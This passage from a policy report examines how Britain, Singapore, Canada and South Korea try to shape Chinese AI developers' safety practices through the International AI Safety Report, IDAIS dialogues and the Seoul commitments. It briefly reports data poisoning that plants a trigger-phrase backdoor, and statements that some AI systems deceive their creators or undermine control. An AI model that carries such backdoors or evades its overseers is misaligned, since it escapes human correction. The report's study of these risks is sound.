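| Senior advisers | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
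| Writer | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng | Kwan Yee Ng |
| Company reviewers | None named | 14, one of them Chinese | 18, none of them Chinese |

Zeng was still China's nominee in July 2025, according to the UK government's membership notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The table leaves out Hong Kong, where one university supplied a writer for the report's interim version and first edition.

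All four also have ties to Singapore's meetings. Yao, Zhang and Ng helped run the 2026 meeting, and the organisers of the 2025 meeting published a profile of Zeng. Britain and Singapore are reaching many of the same people. This probably helps keep the British report and the Singapore Consensus consistent, but it also means that the British report extends the hosts' reach into China less than it would if it involved different people.

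China has also stayed on the report's panel, while the United States has apparently left. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists 29 countries that nominated a panel member. China is among them, but the United States, which had a nominee in July 2025, is not. Staying is easy for China because participating countries take on no obligations, but that was equally true for the United States.

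### One company reviewer, then none

The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), thanks several British organisations and three individual researchers, but no companies. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, names 14 industry reviewers, including Zhipu as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

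The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names 18 industry reviewers, none of them Chinese. Companies new to the list include OpenAI and South Korea's Naver and LG AI Research. Alibaba and Tencent, which both attended the Bletchley summit, are not on either edition's list. The acknowledgements also list dozens of informal reviewers without giving their employers, so someone from a Chinese company could be among them.

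The number of Chinese companies fell from one to zero, while at Singapore's meetings the number of large Chinese companies with a contributor rose from zero to four. These numbers are too small to show a trend. The acknowledgements don't show whether the secretariat asked Chinese companies and received no answer, or didn't ask them.

Zhipu's place on the 2025 list is still the best evidence that any Chinese developer took part. The acknowledgements credit the company itself, whereas Singapore's contributors gave their views as individuals. But they don't show who at Zhipu read the draft, what that person thought, or whether the writers changed anything in response. Reviewing the draft also doesn't mean that Zhipu accepted it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for that edition, describes the comments from industry as valuable but maintains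 that neither industry nor governments influenced the content.

### Chinese developers in the 2026 edition

Chinese companies appear in the 2026 edition much more often as subjects than as participants. A table of examples lists 12 language systems, five of them Chinese: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table also includes Alibaba among the image generators and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5 among the AI agents.

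According to Xu's article, the edition also reports that China accounted for 24.2% of the world's notable models in 2024, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have narrowed the gap with leading closed models, in some cases to less than a year. She adds that it covers the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies.

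The report's material on open-weight models bears most directly on how Chinese AI companies behave. It raises much the same worries as the Singapore Consensus. Stephen Casper, one of the report's writers, told a Washington seminar in February 2026 that there is "a pretty rich toolkit" for making closed models safe. For open models, Xu reports, he saw the main bottlenecks as risk management and governance as well as unsolved technical problems.

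If Casper is right, Chinese open-weight developers need, among other things, a decision to test a model thoroughly and hold it back if the results are bad. A scientific review can set out the reasons for that decision, but someone with authority at the company, or over it, has to make it.

The edition also counts 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025. In these documents, a developer explains how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. A count like this could put some pressure on companies without a framework, especially if customers or investors asked them why they had none. But the report doesn't tell anyone to publish one.

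### Reception in China

According to the membership notice, panel members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries. For example, the Australian Government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) summarises the report and names the country's panel member and its outside reviewers.

The public signs of something similar in China are few:

- **A translated summary.** Bengio's *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025) is a Chinese version of the first edition's executive summary. The British government issued it, together with versions in Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish. It makes the findings easier to read in Beijing, but it is evidence of British effort and not of Chinese demand.
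- **A university notice.** Liu and Yuan's *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026) comes from two research assistants at an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. It is a short introduction that links to a longer post on the Chinese platform WeChat. Academics in China are therefore reading the report, which is no surprise given that Chinese academics helped to produce it.
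- **Newspaper coverage.** Xu's article is longer, but she wrote it in English, from Washington, about a seminar at an American think tank. It gives prominence to China's own framework and companies, and has no comment from any Chinese developer.

None of these is a Chinese policy paper, a company's safety policy or a technical report on a Chinese model. Such documents may still cite the report, since many are published only in Chinese and a passing reference is easy to miss. But if the report had become a standard reference for Chinese developers, a document that cites it should be easier to find.

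Zeng's other work offers a more promising route. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The contributors include two people from Alibaba Cloud and two from CAICT. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, around 40 experts contributed to the report, and the conference is China's highest-profile forum on governing cyberspace.

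Zeng, the Chinese government's nominee to the British report, has worked on AI safety with Alibaba Cloud staff in a setting that Chinese officials take seriously. If he drew on what he had learned from the British drafts, those ideas could have reached a company through this work. But Zeng has worked on AI safety for years and could have brought the same ideas without joining Bengio's panel. To make the case for British influence, someone would have to trace a term or finding in the later report to the British one, and then show that Alibaba Cloud had used it.

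Zeng and Yao are also among the leaders of CnAISDA, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Chinese institutions launched the network in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The two men are well placed to tell officials and other researchers about the report, though there is no public record of what they have told them.

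Chinese ideas have certainly reached the report. The 2026 edition covers China's governance framework and Chinese companies' commitments, much as the Singapore report on AI agents used Chinese guidelines as an example. This may make the report more acceptable in Beijing, but it doesn't show that the report changed anything there.

### Can a review that recommends nothing change a company?

Supporters of the report can argue that a shared body of evidence influences companies slowly and indirectly. Officials use it when they write rules, engineers use it when they choose methods, and eventually a company that ignores a well-known danger looks careless. On this view, the report has influence because it changes what informed people take for granted, so signatures and citations are the wrong way to measure it.

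Some of its findings could plausibly work this way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *Second Key Update* (2025), a shorter report between the two full editions, describes research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. As few as 250 malicious documents can make a model of any size misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. An engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba who read this would have a good commercial reason to check the company's training data, even if nobody recommended it.

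The same update covers a safeguard with a bigger drawback for companies, filtering the training data, which the Singapore Consensus also discusses. Filtering seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. But it may also remove abilities that customers want. For example, a model that is good at writing code is valuable partly because of skills that a hacker could use too. A company can learn from this evidence what it would gain and lose by filtering, and one that cares mostly about sales may decide against it.

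The objection that the International AI Safety Report requires nothing of anyone is therefore strongest where safety is expensive. Because its text contains no commitments for a company to accept, even a fully successful edition could not satisfy the second link of the four-link test from the start of this report. Any influence would have to show up in transmission and changed conduct.

In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview published by Transformer, Bengio argued that efforts to reduce the risks are lagging and that the next step is up to policymakers. For a Chinese company, those policymakers are mostly in Beijing. Britain can give them better evidence but can't make them use it.

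Zhipu is the closest thing to a test of whether contact with the report is enough to influence a Chinese developer. It reviewed the 2025 edition, and in May 2024 it had signed the Seoul commitments, under which companies promised to publish safety frameworks. As of November 2025, neither Zhipu nor the other two Chinese signatories had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

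Zhipu's failure to publish is only weak evidence against the report's influence. Several Western signatories had not published either, and only ten months had passed since the first full edition came out. Zhipu could also have improved its testing without telling anyone, in which case the missing document would make the company look worse than it was.

The report also goes out of date quickly, and better evidence won't solve that. The 2026 edition draws on research published before December 2025, and the Moonshot model in its table is Kimi K2. By July 2026 Moonshot was launching Kimi K3. The report's general warnings about open-weight models applied equally to K3, but Moonshot would have had to test K3 itself to find out how dangerous it was.

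## Unofficial dialogues and the part played by Canada and Korea

Governments back both Singapore's meetings and the British report. Chinese and Western scientists also meet in Track II dialogues, where private experts speak only for themselves. The best-known series on AI safety is probably the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has met five times since 2023. Several executives of Chinese companies have signed its statements.

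The organisers, partners and known funders of IDAIS do not include the Canadian or South Korean government. Both countries look like natural sponsors for such meetings, since some of the leading scientists work in Canada and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit.

### How a Track II meeting works

An organiser, usually a think tank or non-profit, raises the money and invites the participants. Dialogues between the United States and China often have one organiser from each country. For example, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a Beijing meeting that the Committee ran with the China-U.S. Green Fund. At the meeting, the eighth round of that dialogue, former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry talked off the record over four days.

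"Off the record" means participants don't publicly attribute remarks to each other. The organisers can still publish an agreed text and a list of participants, as they did here. Outsiders can therefore find out who attended and what they were all willing to accept, but not who objected to an earlier draft or what someone from a company admitted about its products.

Participants usually have no formal duty to report back. Those who do brief officials may have the most effect early on. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says Brookings' long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI and national security took up new issues before governments had fully formed their positions.

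A company researcher might report back by telling the head of safety about a test she heard described at dinner, and nobody outside the company would know. IDAIS has tried to make reporting more direct by arranging for the scientists to present their statements to officials and, in China, to company executives.

Government money can pay for the venue, flights, interpreters and the staff who prepare drafts, and it can give the government some say over the guest list. A country that paid for a dialogue could ask the organiser to invite safety staff from DeepSeek and Moonshot instead of more professors, but it couldn't make those companies accept.

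Who funds a dialogue also affects who is willing to attend. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a think-tank guide written shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, advises organisers to seek non-partisan funding and avoid bias for or against the United States or China. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote it, now runs the organisation behind IDAIS. This advice suggests a useful role for middle powers, because Beijing would probably be less suspicious of a grant from Ottawa or Seoul than of one from Washington. It would probably still have some suspicion, since Canada and South Korea are both American allies.

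### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, now runs the series. The forum started as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

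| Meeting | Organisers | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | The four founding scientists | Coordinated action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
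| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Lab | AI systems that deceive people or escape their control |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Two of the five meetings were in Britain, but the British government did not help organise either. The London meeting took place at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names a non-profit and an Oxford research group as the hosts. IDAIS is therefore better evidence of what private organisers can do than of what host governments can.

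Much of the money comes from American foundations. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two more grants, worth $1,167,513 in total, for the Forum's policy work, which goes beyond the dialogues. The four grants come to about $1.6 million, which any of the four middle powers could easily afford. According to IDAIS, the Forum takes no money from companies that develop AI.

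The statements have become more specific. At Ditchley Park, the scientists called for coordinated global action to keep uncontrolled development from creating unacceptable risks. Five months later, in Beijing, they proposed prohibiting developers from building systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, or deceive their creators. They also proposed prohibiting systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

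In Venice the scientists discussed how to enforce such limits. Their statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, said that frontier developers must show their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines. It also suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. This would give countries real leverage, but the scientists recommending it had no government backing.

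In July 2025, the Shanghai statement said that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. It called for mandatory safety evaluations, red teaming, and monitoring before and after release.

The London statement was the most demanding of developers. Tsinghua AIR published its full text, which warns that people with very few resources could gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. It calls on governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. It also calls on them to write these rules into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The statement describes delay as especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

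The signatories also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. They acknowledged that filtering would not be enough in the long run, but thought it could slow the spread of these abilities while researchers worked on stronger safeguards. For closed models, they asked for identity checks on users and closer monitoring of use.

Participants at the second Singapore meeting, a month later, asked much less of companies, although Bengio, Yao and Zhang took part in both meetings. This is probably because the scientists in London were recommending policy to governments and could demand more of companies without needing their agreement.

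### Seven signatures from Chinese companies

The signatory lists for the first four meetings give people's employers, and they contain seven signatures from people listed with current posts at Chinese companies. The 2023 and 2024 lists are in IDAIS, and the Shanghai list is in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Signatory | Position |
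|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | None | |
| Beijing, 2024 | Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive, Zhipu |
| Beijing, 2024 | Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance |
| Beijing, 2024 | Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI |
| Beijing, 2024 | Tian Suning | Chairman, AsiaInfo Group and China Broadband Capital |
| Venice, 2024 | Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu, and professor at Tsinghua |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun |
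| Shanghai, 2025 | Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI |

Four of the seven came from companies that train advanced general-purpose models, two from Zhipu and one each from ByteDance and StepFun. Nobody signed as an employee of Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Ya-Qin Zhang used to be president of Baidu, but that doesn't give him a say over what it does now.

American developers had even fewer signatories than Chinese companies. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of an American developer on the four lists. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, was an adviser to xAI. The dialogues were mainly for scientists, and few companies from either country were represented among the signatories, so the small number of Chinese companies does not show that they were unusually reluctant.

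The Chinese signatories were senior, though. It was unclear whether the Alibaba and ByteDance employees who contributed in Singapore had any say over their companies' models, but Zhang Peng was a founder and the chief executive of Zhipu. If the Beijing dialogue convinced him that Zhipu should test its models for deception, he could have ordered the tests himself.

His signature is also the best evidence of acceptance so far, because a chief executive can speak for a company. However, the list gives his title but doesn't indicate that he signed on Zhipu's behalf. It is fair to conclude that the head of a leading Chinese developer endorsed the red lines, but not that the company adopted them as policy.

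Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months later, and the Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that no other Chinese frontier company had done so. This sequence suggests that the Beijing meeting may have influenced Zhipu, but ByteDance's head of research had also signed in Beijing, and ByteDance did not join the Seoul commitments. A company that already cared about its international reputation might have signed both, even if the first meeting had no effect on it.

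Signing the red lines in March 2024 also didn't require Zhipu to cancel anything, because few people thought that a Chinese model was about to copy itself across the internet or help someone build a biological weapon. The signature would have been much stronger evidence of commitment if Zhipu had already finished a model that crossed one of the lines.

Six of the seven signatures come from the two meetings in China. The organisers describe meetings between the scientists and Chinese company leaders in Beijing and Shanghai, but not at Ditchley Park or in Venice. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Beijing meeting, names Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the developer 01.AI, as one of those leaders. In Venice, the scientists presented their statement to policymakers.

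This pattern has ordinary explanations, since Zhang Peng could attend a meeting in Beijing without travelling and the Beijing Academy of AI presumably knew whom to invite. Paying for a meeting in China may therefore be a better way to reach senior people at Chinese companies than hosting one in Toronto or Seoul. Four large Chinese companies had contributors at Singapore's 2026 meeting, so a foreign location does not always keep them away, but nobody on Singapore's list is known to be as senior as Zhang Peng.

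### Twelve dialogues between China and the West

IDAIS is one of several dialogue series. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that Concordia AI counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. He gives only the total and doesn't separate dialogues that included developers from those among security experts, so the figure is of little use for judging companies' involvement.

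Other unofficial dialogues vary in subject and participants. The Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua deals with national security, including the risk that AI causes a military crisis to escalate by accident. The digital economy dialogue covers semiconductors and includes people from industry. At a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026, representatives of Chinese government agencies and think tanks met the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and others, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). AI was only one topic, alongside trade and political trust.

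Counting dialogues is a poor way to measure influence on companies, because a dialogue about nuclear weapons and AI, for example, could be very valuable without involving DeepSeek. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends that international industry groups either bring Chinese companies into their existing dialogues or set up separate ones with them. It singles out content provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of text, sound or video came from. Company engineers could discuss that in detail, probably with little risk to their trade secrets.

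Kimmel also polled 13 people about what official talks between the United States and China could achieve. Seven were former American officials, and six took part in Track II work on AI safety. Each rated 12 topics for importance and for the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress.

Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They gave only two topics a better than even chance, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix security holes in open-source software. The Track II participants were more optimistic about nearly everything. The poll was tiny and drew heavily on Kimmel's own contacts, so its results deserve little weight. Still, people who run or attend dialogues have reason to think well of them, which matters when their own accounts are the main evidence of success.

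### What Canada and Korea have supported

Canada and South Korea have supported an unofficial dialogue on AI, but it was with each other. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Canada-Republic of Korea Track 1.5 Dialogue* describes a meeting in Seoul on 9 July 2025, which the foundation organised with South Korea's Science and Technology Policy Institute and the Canadian embassy. People from government, industry and universities in both countries took part.

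Most of the agenda was about what Canada and South Korea could do for each other, though rivalry between the United States and China was part of the background. Participants discussed sales of Canadian natural gas to help power Korean AI, Korean chips for Canadian data centres, and common rules on data and intellectual property. A meeting like this might help two middle powers agree on a shared policy, but this one gave neither country any contact with a Chinese developer.

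There is no documented Canadian or South Korean government support for unofficial talks that do include Chinese participants. IDAIS has never met in either country. Its organisers and named partners are American, British and Chinese institutions, and the grants described above are from American foundations. Either government could have helped without leaving a public trace, for example through a small grant or a private meeting. But the public record of IDAIS contains no example to support an argument that either country influences Chinese companies by sponsoring such talks.

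Canadian scientists, however, have taken part in IDAIS. Bengio helped to found it and signed the statement at every meeting. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Roger Grosse, also of Toronto, signed at Ditchley Park, and Gillian Hadfield was at Toronto when she signed in Beijing.

Their universities receive public money, so Canadian taxpayers have helped to support the careers that made these people worth inviting. That may be a real contribution, but funding a professor's research is different from convening a dialogue. The Canadian government didn't choose the guests, set the subject or decide which Chinese companies the scientists would meet, and it can't claim credit for persuading Zhang Peng just because Bengio is Canadian. Bengio would keep most of his contacts if he moved to another country.

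South Korea's role is smaller still. No Korean institution appears on the first four IDAIS lists. Korea has contributed through official channels, including the 2024 summit. According to Singapore AISI, Korea's AI safety institute and China's CAICT also contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. That gave Korean and Chinese experts a chance to work on the same text, but Singapore was the host.

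Singapore has also been more active in IDAIS itself. Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads its AI safety institute, signed the Beijing and Venice statements, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official at IMDA, signed the Venice one. A middle power can therefore take part in an unofficial dialogue without hosting or paying for it. When Singapore set up its own meeting in 2025, it already knew some of the Chinese scientists it would need.

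The four countries in this report do not all follow the same policy. The case for states convening scientific dialogues rests almost entirely on Singapore and Britain. Canada has famous scientists and South Korea has held a summit, but neither substitutes for a record of getting Chinese companies to take part in talks.

### Frank talk that nobody can check

Track II appeals to company staff mainly because it is confidential. Suppose a StepFun engineer knew that her team had cut short a safety test because a competitor was about to launch. She would not admit this at a public conference, where it could embarrass the company or attract a regulator's attention. In a private meeting she might describe the problem, and someone from Anthropic might explain how to run the same test in half the time. Both companies' models could become safer without either company announcing anything.

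But participants still have reasons to be careful in private talks. Guest and Williams describe two ways participants could reveal more than their governments want. They might share a secret on purpose to build trust, or give something away by accident, for example by discussing which research areas their companies are investing in. Sharing safety knowledge can also improve a rival's product. For example, a technique for steering a model's behaviour reduces some risks but also makes the model more useful to customers.

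Guest and Williams therefore suggest subjects with less commercial or military value, such as detecting abnormal behaviour in a system or keeping several AI systems safe when they interact. These choices are sensible but narrow what a dialogue can do. The most useful thing a developer could disclose might be that its next model had failed a dangerous-capability test, which is also the kind of information its government and managers would most want to keep inside the company.

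However, the same privacy makes claims of success almost impossible to check. IDAIS reports that scientists in Shanghai met senior executives of Chinese technology companies, but its account doesn't name the companies or describe how the executives responded. According to FAR.AI, officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but this may have been only politeness.

Ya-Qin Zhang has made the strongest public claim for the series. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a reference when writing policies and regulations. Zhang is one of the series' founders, and he didn't name a policy or regulation that anyone could compare with the statements, though he is well connected and may know of cases he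 can't discuss.

Kimmel sets out a harsher view, common among American critics of Beijing, that China has an incentive to talk at length and concede little, because talks make it look responsible and can delay binding rules. These critics also warn that the United States and China may use the same words differently. When Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may partly mean technology that foreigners can't use against China. Kimmel accepts some of these points but still thinks the countries can cooperate where their interests overlap, as they do in keeping dangerous biological knowledge away from terrorists.

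The critics' argument is about governments and applies less well to companies. Zhipu can't delay an American regulation by sending its chief scientist to Venice. But because the dialogues are private, a company can look responsible without anyone finding out whether its practices match the statement.

Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who work for CAICT rather than a company, may be the Shanghai signatories who could do most to spread the statement. Both hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which coordinates voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. Wei chairs its general working group, and Hu chairs a group on AI security governance. They could raise an idea from Shanghai with companies that had sent nobody. The idea might then appear in the AIIA's published documents, which outsiders can compare with the Shanghai statement.

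Organisers could make the direct effect on companies easier to check without giving up confidentiality. A year after each meeting, the Safe AI Forum could ask every company signatory whether their company had changed any test, safeguard or release decision because of the meeting, and publish the answers of those who agreed to publication. A government that wanted to fund IDAIS could make this a condition of its grant. Companies could still refuse, but readers could at least see which ones had answered.

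## Safety pledges signed by Chinese companies

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu and the other companies that signed promised, in their own names, to publish a safety document before the next summit. This is probably the closest that hosting talks has come to placing an obligation on a Chinese developer. Zhipu's Zhang Peng had signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, but his signature set no deadline by which outsiders could check on the company.

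### What companies promised in Seoul

The full text and the names of the first 16 companies are in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents. At the centre of the pledge is a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous:

1. The company sets thresholds, meaning levels at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It explains how it chose them and gives examples.
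2. It describes the safeguards that will keep its models below the thresholds, and monitors how close each model comes.
3. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard is good enough, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company also promised that by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, it would publish a safety framework showing how it does this.

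The pledge gives companies wide discretion. They choose their own thresholds, consider outside evaluators' results only "as appropriate", and may withhold commercially sensitive information. The pledge covers only frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A Chinese developer whose best model was several months behind could therefore argue that the promises about testing and halting did not yet apply to it. That would be a weak reason not to publish a framework, since Canada's Cohere and South Korea's Naver were also behind the leaders and both published one.

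Several clauses of the pledge give a role to a company's "home government", which for Zhipu is the Chinese government. Companies should consult that government on thresholds where appropriate, and can share information with it that they can't make public. So Zhipu could keep much of the pledge by talking to Chinese officials, and the hosts might never hear about it.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, shows that the leaders of all four middle powers joined the summit's declaration but China did not. China also did not join the next day's agreement by 27 countries and the EU to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

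### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. In its press release, the UK government highlighted that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce.

The hosts' side had tried to get more Chinese companies to sign. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the people behind the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, does not name the companies or explain why they did not sign, but he cautions that they may still have been interested.

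Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the pledge, records that update, and MLex (2025) noted the increase in Chinese signatories. The American companies Magic and Nvidia joined at the same time, bringing the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed in November 2025.

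All three Chinese signatures meet the second link of the four-link test because each company accepted the text in its own name. The first obligation this created was publication.

### The missing frameworks

None of the three Chinese companies appears to have published a framework. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list with links to the published frameworks. Soon after the Paris deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed all three companies among those yet to publish, and METR still listed them that way in December 2025. Without a framework, readers have no public thresholds or halting conditions to compare with the companies' promises.

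| Home of the company | Signatories | Framework published by December 2025 | Related document only | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | None | None | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| United States | 11 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| Elsewhere | 6 | Cohere, G42, Naver | Samsung | Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute |

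IBM had summarised its existing rules without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Zhipu, however, described its framework as "Published & Implementation in progress" in a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which also let companies answer that they had no official framework published yet. In November the institute gave Zhipu the same status in a comparison of eight companies, probably relying on that answer. But AI Frontiers said in October that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

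METR's list is the better evidence, because a company that has published a framework can easily prove it with a link. Zhipu may have been referring to a Chinese-language document or to information it had given to an industry body, or it may have chosen the most flattering answer.

The survey suggests that Zhipu privately does some of what it promised. Zhipu reported a written policy requiring it to notify a regulator if tests put a model above its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. Neither OpenAI nor xAI had such a policy. Zhipu also claimed to have retrained its model on dangerous tasks in subjects including biology, chemistry and hacking to see how harmful it could become. But it treated the details of its safety teams as confidential, so outsiders have only the company's word for most of this.

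The stock-market listing documents of Zhipu and MiniMax may reveal more. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes them as a new source on how the two companies talk about safety. But companies write such documents for investors, and a list of business risks does not replace a commitment to stop at a threshold.

No Chinese signatory is publicly known to have abandoned a model because of the Seoul pledge. The closest case was in August 2026, when Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

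### Western companies missed the deadline too

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, checked the original 16 signatories after the deadline. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reports that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Since Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16, at least nine of the ten that didn't fully comply came from elsewhere. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta, xAI and France's Mistral among them.

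Missing the deadline was therefore a general failure. The Chinese companies' record on publishing anything at all looks worse, because none of the three had a framework by December 2025, while 12 of the 17 other signatories did. If publication had nothing to do with nationality, there would be about a 5% chance that all three were among the eight companies without a full framework. But three companies is a very small sample, and start-ups such as Inflection AI and Mistral had not published either.

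Nvidia is probably the most telling comparison. It signed on the same day as MiniMax and 01.AI, three days before the February 2025 deadline, and all three missed it. By December, Nvidia had published a framework, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not. A late start therefore explains why they had no framework in February better than why they still had none ten months later.

The Western record doesn't prove that the Seoul summit worked either. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit. Anthropic had one before it made any promise to Britain or South Korea. Publishing is also only part of the pledge, and the Future of Life Institute could not establish how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put their frameworks into practice.

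Western companies have also weakened their promises to halt work. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to delay certain potentially dangerous work on its own when it believed it lacked a significant lead over competitors. If a company known for its safety policies considers the disadvantage of delaying alone too great, Zhipu is unlikely to accept that disadvantage because of a pledge to two foreign governments.

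Neither host set a penalty for missing the deadline, and later summits produced broader texts. Eighty-six countries, including China and the United States, backed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

### Seventeen companies sign at home

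On 24 December 2024 the AIIA, the industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry, launched its own AI Safety Commitments with 17 signatories. They include most of the Chinese developers that had stayed out of the Seoul pledge:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine.
- **Model start-ups:** DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.
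- **Others:** SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

Seventeen Chinese companies have signed the domestic safety pledge, including all three that signed the Seoul commitments. The other 14, among them DeepSeek and Alibaba, have signed only the domestic pledge, so it is the one that matters for them. Moonshot and StepFun have signed neither.

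The AIIA pledge has no penalties either, but CAICT, which works closely with the alliance, did follow up with signatories. It asked them for details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

At Shanghai's AI conference that July, CAICT and the AIIA launched a website summarising 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. Readers can't tell from a statement that signatories "test models before release" whether DeepSeek tested its latest model, or what it would have done with a bad result.

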